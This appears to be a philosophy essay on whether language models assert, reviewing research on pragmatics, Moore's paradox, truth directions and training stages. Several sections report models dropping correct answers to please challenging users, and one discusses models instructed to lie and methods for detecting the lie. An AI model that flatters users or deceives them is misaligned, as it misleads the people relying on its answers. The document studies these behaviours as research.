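The studies of children give good evidence that the ingredients of assertion develop gradually, at least across a group, but a child could still become an asserter at a threshold. A teenager's judgement and self-control develop over many years, yet in many countries she becomes a legal adult all at once, on her eighteenth birthday. The law draws a sharp line because a shopkeeper, for example, needs to know whether a contract with her is binding.

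The status of asserter might serve a similar purpose, since hearers need to know whom they can hold to their word. But nobody has fixed an age for it, and parents don't seem to need one. They may take a three-year-old's word about the zoo but not about who broke the vase, and each year they hold her a little more responsible for what she says. If an asserter is someone whose word others have a right to rely on and complain about, and these rights grow gradually, then it makes sense to say that a child becomes an asserter gradually. This gives Green and Michel at least part of the "clear sense" they found missing in talk of degrees.

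Proto-assertion could also be a separate status, like that of a learner driver, whose learner's licence starts on one date and whose full licence replaces it on another. On this reading, there would be two thresholds instead of one, so an intermediate category doesn't by itself make the change gradual. However, Williams and Bayne describe features that emerge "in piecemeal fashion", which suggests a continuous scale.

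The boundary of the word "assert" might be vague even if there is no such thing as a partial assertion. Suppose one of the friends in the pub says "You're on" in a half-joking tone. It may be unclear whether they have made a bet, and there may even be no fact that would settle it, but nobody would conclude that the loser owes half the money. Green and Michel could likewise say that it may be unclear where in the hundred upgrades to Traffic I the machine begins to assert, even though no machine in the middle makes half-assertions.

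Green and Michel's remark is also about acts, whereas Williams and Bayne mainly discuss the capacity to perform them. A novice archer improves gradually, but each of her arrows either hits the target or misses. A chatbot's capacity to assert could likewise grow gradually even if each of its outputs either is an assertion or isn't. This would reconcile the two views if all that grew was how often the speaker succeeded. The toddler is a harder case because we're unsure whether this particular "zoo!" is an assertion, and counting her other attempts wouldn't help.

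### Averages and products

Even if we could measure every condition for assertion, we'd still have to decide how to combine the measurements. Suppose there are five conditions: understanding, belief, sensitivity to the hearer, a grasp of norms and something to lose. Suppose also that a model meets each to degree 0.5 early in training, 0.7 in the middle and 0.9 at the end, where 1 is the level of a typical adult. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how to measure the conditions this precisely.

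| Way of combining the conditions | Early | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the five | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Product of the five | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.59 |
| Are all five at least 0.8? | No | No | Yes |

The training is the same in all three rows. The average rises by 0.2 at each step. The product, which is $0.7^5 \approx 0.17$ at the middle stage, rises by about 0.14 and then by about 0.42, so the second half of training seems to matter about three times as much as the first. If each condition has a minimum level of 0.8, the model doesn't count as an asserter until late in training, and then it becomes one all at once.

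We couldn't choose between the rows by collecting more data about the model, because each row reflects a different view of assertion. The average suits the view that strength in one respect can make up for weakness in another. The product suits the view that a serious weakness in any respect undermines everything else. A minimum level for each condition suits the traditional approach of listing what a speaker must have.

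Whether we average the scores or multiply them also affects how we compare speakers. Suppose a chatbot scores 0.9 on four conditions and 0.1 on having something to lose, while a toddler scores 0.6 on all five. The chatbot has the higher average, 0.74 to 0.60, but the toddler has the slightly higher product, about 0.08 to 0.07. If the chatbot had nothing to lose, its product would be zero whatever its other scores, which is roughly Butlin and Viebahn's verdict on current systems. Williams and Bayne's more generous reading of the same result fits the average better. But Williams and Bayne don't give a rule for combining the features, so it is hard to say how much a missing one should count against a speaker.

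Machine-learning researchers have had a similar dispute about "emergent abilities", which seem to appear suddenly once models reach a certain size. Critics argued that the scoring can produce the jump. Suppose a test has five-digit answers and gives credit only if every digit is right. If a model's chance of getting each digit right rises from 0.5 to 0.7 and then to 0.9, and the digits are independent, its score will go from 3% to 17% to 59%. If the test gave credit for each correct digit, the score would rise steadily from 50% to 70% to 90%.

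A sudden jump can still be real. If the five digits are the combination to a safe, four correct digits won't open it, and the strict score is the one that matters. A theorist who thinks assertion has a threshold therefore needs to show that it is more like opening a safe than like answering an exam question that can earn partial marks. A sudden rise in a graph can't show this if the rise depends on a scoring rule that already assumes it.

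### What changes from stage to stage

*The Pragmatic Mind of Machines* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 models on pragmatic competence, the ability to understand what speakers mean in context. In one dialogue, two colleagues are leaving work on a Friday, and one asks whether the other is going to the gym. He could reply that he's been slacking off and needs to catch up, or ask whether he ever does anything else on a Friday. The models had to explain what the speaker meant by a given reply and why someone might choose it over the alternative. GPT-4.1 judged their explanations against reference answers that GPT-4o wrote and three human annotators approved.

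Six models were available after pretraining, after instruction tuning and after preference training, and the other four only as base models. Base models with seven or eight billion parameters averaged about 6 out of 10, and most models scored 8 or more after preference training. GPT-4.1 also compared explanations from different stages in pairs.

| Model | Instruction-tuned version beat base version | Preference-trained version beat instruction-tuned version |
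|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 80.2% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 72.4% | 76.9% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 43.2% | 92.3% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 67.6% | 55.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.7% | 68.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61.3% | 90.4% |

No single stage stands out as the point where this ability arrives. Preference training produced the higher win rate in four models and instruction tuning did in the other two, while the largest OLMo 2 model did worse after instruction tuning than before it. Win rates also don't measure the size of an improvement. A preference-trained model could win every comparison with explanations that were only slightly better. The growth that Yu and colleagues describe is mostly gradual, although they call pragmatic competence "emergent".

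They also give an example of a threshold that later models didn't reproduce. In 2023, Ruis and colleagues found that only models tuned on example instructions did significantly better than chance on a test of interpreting indirect answers. The base version of GPT-3 scored 57.7%. When Yu and colleagues repeated the test with newer base models, OLMo 2 7B scored 71.7% and OLMo 2 32B scored 75.5%. Instruction tuning had looked essential partly because the older base models were weak.

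The gym test doesn't measure assertion, because the models were explaining somebody else's words. If a model can assert, its explanations may be assertions whether they are good or poor, but the test scores only their quality. Yu and colleagues also gave every model the assistant-style prompt from Lin and colleagues' work on untuned models, so even the base models were continuing text in a chat format.

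Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, looked more closely at the timing of changes within preference training. They used a mathematical model of polite speech that psychologists had developed for people. In a typical scenario, someone asks an expert how a cake tasted, and the expert privately gives it between one and five stars. The language model chooses what the expert would say from eight options, such as "amazing" or "not amazing". The psychologists' model gives each possible remark $u$ a total value when the true rating is $s$:

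$$U(u, s) = \omega_{\text{inf}} U_{\text{inf}}(u, s) + \omega_{\text{soc}} U_{\text{soc}}(u) + \omega_{\text{pre}} U_{\text{pre}}(u)$$

The three terms are how well the remark conveys the true rating, how good it makes the listener feel, and how well it presents the speaker as having a particular balance of honesty and kindness. A speaker is more likely to choose a remark with a higher total. Murthy and colleagues inferred the weights $\omega$ on the three terms from a language model's choices.

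Researchers trained versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 on two sets of preference data with two training methods, in all eight combinations, and tested copies saved at regular intervals. The weights changed most in the first quarter of preference training. The choice of starting model had a lasting effect and seemed to matter more than the preference data or the method. But both starting models had already been through instruction tuning, so the study doesn't show how a base model changes as it becomes a chatbot.

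Rapid early change isn't a threshold either. A cup of tea cools fastest in the first few minutes without crossing a threshold. We'd need a reason to think that assertion begins at a particular balance of goals, and the weights on those goals don't provide one. A guest who tells her host that his terrible cake was amazing puts little weight on informing him and a good deal on sparing his feelings, yet she has asserted that the cake was amazing. A blunter guest who calls it terrible has also made an assertion. Training that moves a speaker from one guest's priorities to the other's changes what she asserts without making her more or less of an asserter.

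## What evidence would show when a model begins to assert?

Pragmatic skill and politeness can change during training without affecting whether or to what degree a model asserts, so evidence about assertion has to concern something that a theory of assertion requires. Researchers have tested whether models distinguish claiming from reciting, whether they stand by their answers, and whether they have anything like a belief in what they say. Most of these studies used finished chatbots, but open models with published checkpoints let researchers run the same tests on a base model and the models trained from it.

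### Moore's paradox

To test whether models are sensitive to force, Zheng and colleagues built odd sentences from 200 simple propositions. In one, a speaker, Robin, says, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." In the comparison sentences, she says that the gate is closed "but that's okay" or "but it isn't". Overall, the 12 models ranked the odd sentence below the sensible one and above the contradiction, as people do. The models weren't just responding to a familiar string of words, because no family of models accepted the odd sentence more often when its second half was reworded or a remark about another gate was inserted.

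In the worksheet test, the models' acceptance of the odd sentence rose by 53 percentage points with reasoning and 40 without when Robin read the first half aloud. In the control, Robin said "It's my turn, but I don't believe that" during the same exercise, although "It's my turn" wasn't on her worksheet. Acceptance of that sentence fell by 4 points with reasoning and rose by 10 without. The models mostly excused Robin only for the words she was reading.

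The models' answers about what a speaker could say fit the rule that a speaker should assert only what they believe. For example, if Robin has good evidence that a skywalk is safe but believes it isn't because of a feeling, nearly all the models answered that she could say it isn't safe. Most of the Qwen and Gemma models, and Claude Haiku, also answered that she couldn't say "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe it is." But when asked separately who could say that sentence, they accepted someone in exactly her position. With reasoning on, such mismatches occurred in 27% to 58% of the situations where they were possible, depending on the model family.

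A listener who inferred Robin's meaning from what she would be willing to say couldn't make this mistake. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models learned the paradox "as a fact about sentences, not as a requirement on speakers". This conclusion matters most for theories that say a rule of assertion applies only to speakers who understand it. However, many adults who would never utter a Moorean sentence couldn't explain what is wrong with it either. We also can't tell how unusual the models' inconsistency is without people's answers to the same rating task.

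The study can't show when this sensitivity arises, because it didn't include a base model. All 12 models tested were finished chat or reasoning models, from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families plus Claude Haiku 5.5. The study also tested how the models judged Robin, not how they judged their own words. In a first-person version, researchers could ask a model to read out "The capital of Australia is Sydney" and, separately, to name the capital, adding a comment each time. A model that distinguishes reciting from answering should readily disown the sentence it read, but hardly ever its own answer. If a base model did this too when continuing a classroom transcript, sensitivity to force wouldn't be a sign of post-training.

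### Standing by an answer

Commitment theories concern what happens after a claim. In *Are conversational large language models speakers?* (2024), which works from Brandom's theory, Piwek asked two chatbots to multiply large numbers and then challenged the results. Gemini always agreed with the user, even when the user was clearly wrong. ChatGPT-4o promised to recompute after every challenge. Piwek considered both responses appropriate for a machine, but unlike those of a speaker who cares how others assess her contribution.

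These were informal trials of chatbots that have since been replaced. *Certainty robustness* (2026) told newer models "You are wrong!" after they answered. Gemini 3 Pro went from 169 correct answers to 166, because it gave up 14 right answers and corrected 11 wrong ones. GPT-5.2 fell from 133 to 114, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was extremely vulnerable to the same challenge. So at least one recent Gemini model doesn't concede automatically, though the questions were different from Piwek's.

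A model can also sound as if it is backing down while keeping its claim. Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, collected 32,340 replies from 14 models to challenges such as "That's baseless" and "You're not qualified to advise on this." The models kept their original claim in 65% of replies and softened it in another 18%, yet they validated the user in 85%. They apologized in a third of the replies, and in 59% of those they kept the claim intact. An apology from a chatbot is therefore poor evidence that it has retracted its claim.

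GPT-5.2 abandoned its claim in only 0.8% of these replies, against 40% for DeepSeek 7B. It looks very steady here but rather unsteady in *Certainty robustness*, so steadiness seems to depend heavily on the questions and how the model is challenged. The finer categories are approximate, because two human experts agreed only 69% of the time on what had happened to a claim.

A committed speaker shouldn't always hold firm. She should keep claims that survive a challenge and withdraw those that don't, so a good test needs to measure both. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, asked small open models multiple-choice questions and replied to each answer, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The model could then write a reply, and Lee read its final answer from the probabilities it gave to the four letters. If $a$ is the model's initial accuracy, $k$ the share of right answers it abandons and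 $c$ the share of wrong answers it corrects, the challenge changes accuracy by

$$\Delta = (1-a)c - ak$$

The results depended heavily on how much the model could write before its final answer.

| Model and maximum reply length | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 96 tokens | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 points |
| Qwen3-4B, 1,024 tokens | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 points |
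| Qwen3-8B, 96 tokens | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 points |
| Qwen3-8B, 1,024 tokens | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 points |
| OLMo 2 7B, 256 tokens | 16.9% | 27.3% | +1.2 points |
| OLMo 2 7B, 1,024 tokens | 19.7% | 33.7% | +2.2 points |

Only the two gains for Qwen with long replies and the loss for Qwen3-8B with short ones were statistically clear. The challenge contained no information about the right answer, so the extra corrections had to come from the model going back over the question, which is roughly what a speaker should do when challenged. OLMo 2 7B opened about 80% of its replies by conceding, but with long replies it gave up only a fifth of its right answers. When it had to answer at once, it never changed a right answer.

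We'd also want to know whether a model responds to a challenge as a demand for reasons. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that when a user disagrees and offers a short factual answer of their own, the answer has almost all the effect and the disagreement has very little. If merely mentioning "Sydney" shifts a model's answer as much as an objection that names Sydney, the model may be responding to the word and not to the objection. A useful control, from *Who Flips?* (2026), is to show the model an argument for a wrong answer without anyone disagreeing with the model.

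The best evidence about training stages comes from Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They used 11 challenges to test OLMo 3 7B on 1,000 questions that every model in the study had initially answered correctly. The model dropped its right answer 12% of the time after instruction tuning and 32% after preference training, and the rate stayed about the same after the final stage of reinforcement learning. If preference training made models stand by their claims, we would expect the rate to fall after that stage.

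The choice of data seems to have been the cause. In half of the preference pairs, the preferred response came from a large Qwen model that often gave in, and the rejected response came from a small one that rarely did. When the researchers trained on those pairs alone, the model gave in 35% of the time. When they swapped the labels, the rate fell to 0.6%. Hardly any of the training examples showed a user correcting the model, and none showed the model giving up a right answer to please someone. In Tülu 3, whose developers chose the preference data differently, the official preference stage slightly lowered the rate. So preference training can raise or lower the rate. But Blank and colleagues tested only questions that the models had got right, so the 0.6% might come from a model that rarely changes its answers, even wrong ones. Their study also didn't include a base model.

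### Truth inside the network

Theories based on belief need evidence about what happens before the words appear. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked for it in Llama 2 models. They asked a model to label "The city of Chicago is in Canada" as true or false, then replaced small parts of its internal activity, one at a time, with activity recorded when the sentence was about Toronto. Replacing the activity around the last word and the full stop pushed the verdict towards "TRUE". They took that position to be where the model stored whether the whole sentence was true.

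The truth directions used to change the models' verdicts might only track how likely a sentence is to appear in text. Negated sentences can test this, because across many of them the true ones tended to be *less* probable than the false ones. For example, the most likely country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the sentence false. If a direction still picks out the true sentences in such cases, it can't be tracking probability alone.

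However, a base model can develop truth directions without being rewarded for telling the truth, so they aren't a sign of post-training. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a very small network only to predict text in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false ones with false ones. Telling them apart helped the network predict what came next. It memorised individual facts first and learned to separate true from false much later.

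Finding such a direction isn't enough to establish belief either. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria for an internal state to count as belief-like, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right about things the model should know.
- **Coherence:** it is consistent across rewordings, negations and combinations of sentences.
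- **Uniformity:** it works the same way across subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on it when deciding what to output.

A probe, a small program trained to read truth from a network's internal activity, can be accurate without detecting truth. One probe was over 80% accurate on common facts, but only 40 to 60% accurate once the test included sentences containing "not". It had learned something that only correlated with truth in the original examples.

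Later results suggest that current models meet these criteria unevenly. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* found the directions reliable mainly for recalling facts, and much less so when judging a statement required intermediate steps, which counts against uniformity. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* found that pushing a model along most of the subject-specific directions made it more truthful, while pushing it along the general direction made it less so. The general direction, though the most uniform candidate for a belief, therefore did poorly on the criterion of use.

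*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) found a similar gap in Minerva-7B. A probe could tell true premises from false ones with 77% accuracy. But removing the direction the probe relied on restored the truth in none of the 25 cases where the model had stated a falsehood, while removing the direction for the false word restored it in 11. A researcher may therefore be able to read the truth in a network's activity even when that information doesn't control the answer.

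Researchers can also look for beliefs in behaviour, although Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that behaviour alone will reveal stable beliefs. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models about the same case in 16 ways. For a patient who might have kidney disease, the model might state a probability, decide whether to order a test, or accept or refuse a bet. If the model has a degree of belief, a single number inferred from some of its answers should predict the others. This number did predict the other answers of the most capable models, ranking cases correctly about 80 to 95% of the time, but weaker models were much less predictable.

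This is good evidence of belief on theories that define belief by how well it predicts behaviour. It doesn't show which training stage produced the coherence, because the study compared models by capability. Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's inferred belief shifts as it reasons, so some beliefs may belong to one run of a model and not to its weights.

### Why a lie would be better evidence

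Suppose a network's internal state points to Canberra and the model then says "Canberra". The state might be a belief, or it might just be an early stage in producing that word. If the model says "Sydney" instead, the state can't just be preparation for the word that came out. A mismatch between state and output also fits the passage from Bernard Williams that Williams and Bayne quote, which ties assertion to deciding whether to say what one believes.

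We can learn more from a mismatch between a model's internal state and its output than from a match, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a state that only prepares the output would match it 99% of the time, while a mostly honest speaker's belief would match what she says 95% of the time. A match then hardly favours either explanation (0.95/0.99 ≈ 0.96), but a mismatch is five times as likely if there is a separate belief (0.05/0.01 = 5).

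*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures lying by asking for a model's belief separately from the statement under test. It counts something as a belief only if the model's answers to related questions are consistent, and larger models pass this check more often. The method helps separate lies from honest mistakes, but the evidence for the belief still comes from the model's own answers.

An internal test would avoid that problem, but a faulty probe could create an apparent gap between what a model registers and what it says. Researchers could check by changing the belief itself. Suppose a model registers Canberra as the capital but is told to mislead the user and says "Sydney". If researchers altered its internal state so that it registered Sydney as the capital, it should stop saying "Sydney" if it was trying to mislead, but say it more often if that state simply fed its output. Herrmann and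 Levinstein make the underlying point that true beliefs would help both an honest model and a deceptive one, but would lead them to behave differently.

Even a clear gap between what a model says and what it believes wouldn't prove that the model asserts. An actor who says on stage that Sydney is the capital of Australia doesn't believe her line either, and a base model might show the same gap when it writes lines for a swindler. The test therefore needs a version in which the user has asked for a story. A liar and a storyteller may both say "Sydney", but if the user objects, the liar should defend the claim or take it back, while the storyteller can point out that it was only a story.

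### Crossing training with format

A base model that continues plain text and a chatbot that answers in a chat window differ in both training and prompt. To separate the effects of the two, we could give every checkpoint every kind of prompt. OLMo 2 7B is a good choice because AI2 has released the base model, the versions after instruction tuning and preference training, and the final model (*Answering in the User's Variety*, 2026). OLMo 3 is newer, but its chat version starts from a model already tuned on reasoning examples. *Olmo 3* reports that this improved performance, but it would make it less clear what counts as the instruction-tuning step.

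Each of the four OLMo 2 checkpoints would be tested on the same questions in four formats, making 16 combinations: inside an ordinary document, in a plain transcript with a knowledgeable assistant, in the official chat format, and in a transcript whose assistant has a different character. Every prompt would include the same few worked examples, so that a base model doesn't fail just because the task is unclear. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) did something similar for base models, giving them three examples with and without formatting such as lists and emphasis while keeping the content the same.

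The test should use some questions that all four checkpoints can answer and some that none can, so that differences in knowledge aren't mistaken for differences in assertion. Researchers would then give each combination the first-person worksheet test, challenges with room for a full reply, and instructions to mislead the user, with the story version as a control. They would also record the models' internal activity and alter it as described above.

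Let $Y_{s,f}$ be the score on one of these tests for training stage $s$ and format $f$. The effect of the chat format on the base model is

$$Y_{\text{base, chat}} - Y_{\text{base, plain}}$$

and the extra effect that the format has after training is

$$(Y_{\text{final, chat}} - Y_{\text{final, plain}}) - (Y_{\text{base, chat}} - Y_{\text{base, plain}})$$

Suppose the format raises the base model's score from 20 to 70 and the final model's from 25 to 75. Both gain 50 points, so the extra effect is zero, and the prompt accounts for nearly all of the rise from 20 to 75. If the format instead raises the base model's score only from 20 to 25 and the final model's from 20 to 75, the extra effect is 50 points, and the prompt would be bringing out something that training had supplied.

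| Candidate trigger | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Chat format | Scores rise in the base model as soon as it gets a transcript, and later training adds little | The base model scores no better with a transcript than in a document |
| Instruction tuning | The main rise comes after instruction tuning, and survives in plain text | The base model does equally well with a good prompt |
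| Preference training | The main rise comes after preference training, especially in how models handle challenges | Models give in more often without correcting more mistakes |
| Truth rewards | The main rise comes after rewards for correctness, and extends beyond the rewarded subjects | Scores rise only in mathematics, or not at all |
| Persona | Scores depend on how stable the character is, whatever the stage | Changing the character leaves the model's claims and its defence of them unchanged |

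Some existing results are relevant to the table. The rise from 12% to 32% in OLMo 3 counts only partly against preference training, because nobody measured corrections of wrong answers at each stage. The slight fall in Tülu 3 shows why the experiment needs a second family of models. With only one family, we might mistake the effect of one dataset for the effect of a whole method.

Another problem is that truth rewards always follow preference training in OLMo 2, so a late rise might depend on both. OLMo 3 helps separate them because it includes checkpoints trained with reinforcement learning straight from the base model. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) includes such checkpoints in its comparison of 13 versions, and also ran the reasoning models with their reasoning suppressed to separate the effect of the output format from that of the weights. If a directly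 trained model did as well as the full chatbot, neither instruction tuning nor preference training could be necessary. But the verifiable rewards in these pipelines are mostly not about ordinary facts, so a poor score wouldn't rule out an effect from broader truth rewards.

### What the tests can't decide

Even a complete set of results wouldn't show which theory of assertion is right. If scores on the worksheet test rose with the chat format and scores on the challenge test rose with instruction tuning, a theorist who focuses on force and one who focuses on commitment would disagree about when the model began to assert, though both had read the data correctly.

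If an output's function depends on its history, the tests also couldn't show whether the output has a descriptive function. Two models with different training histories might pass and fail all the same tests, so we'd need the training records to tell them apart.

The hardest thing to test is whether losing credibility is bad for a model. We could tell it that users will stop trusting it if it makes another mistake, and see whether it becomes more careful. But it might become more careful because people in its training text do so when warned. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a similar difficulty with bets. We can find out which of two things a person thinks is more likely by offering her a dollar if the one she picks turns out to be true, because she wants the dollar. A model can't receive the dollar, and it's unclear that it would care about money even if it could. A threat to its reputation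 raises the same problem, since we'd have to know that the model had something to lose before we could treat its caution as fear of losing it.
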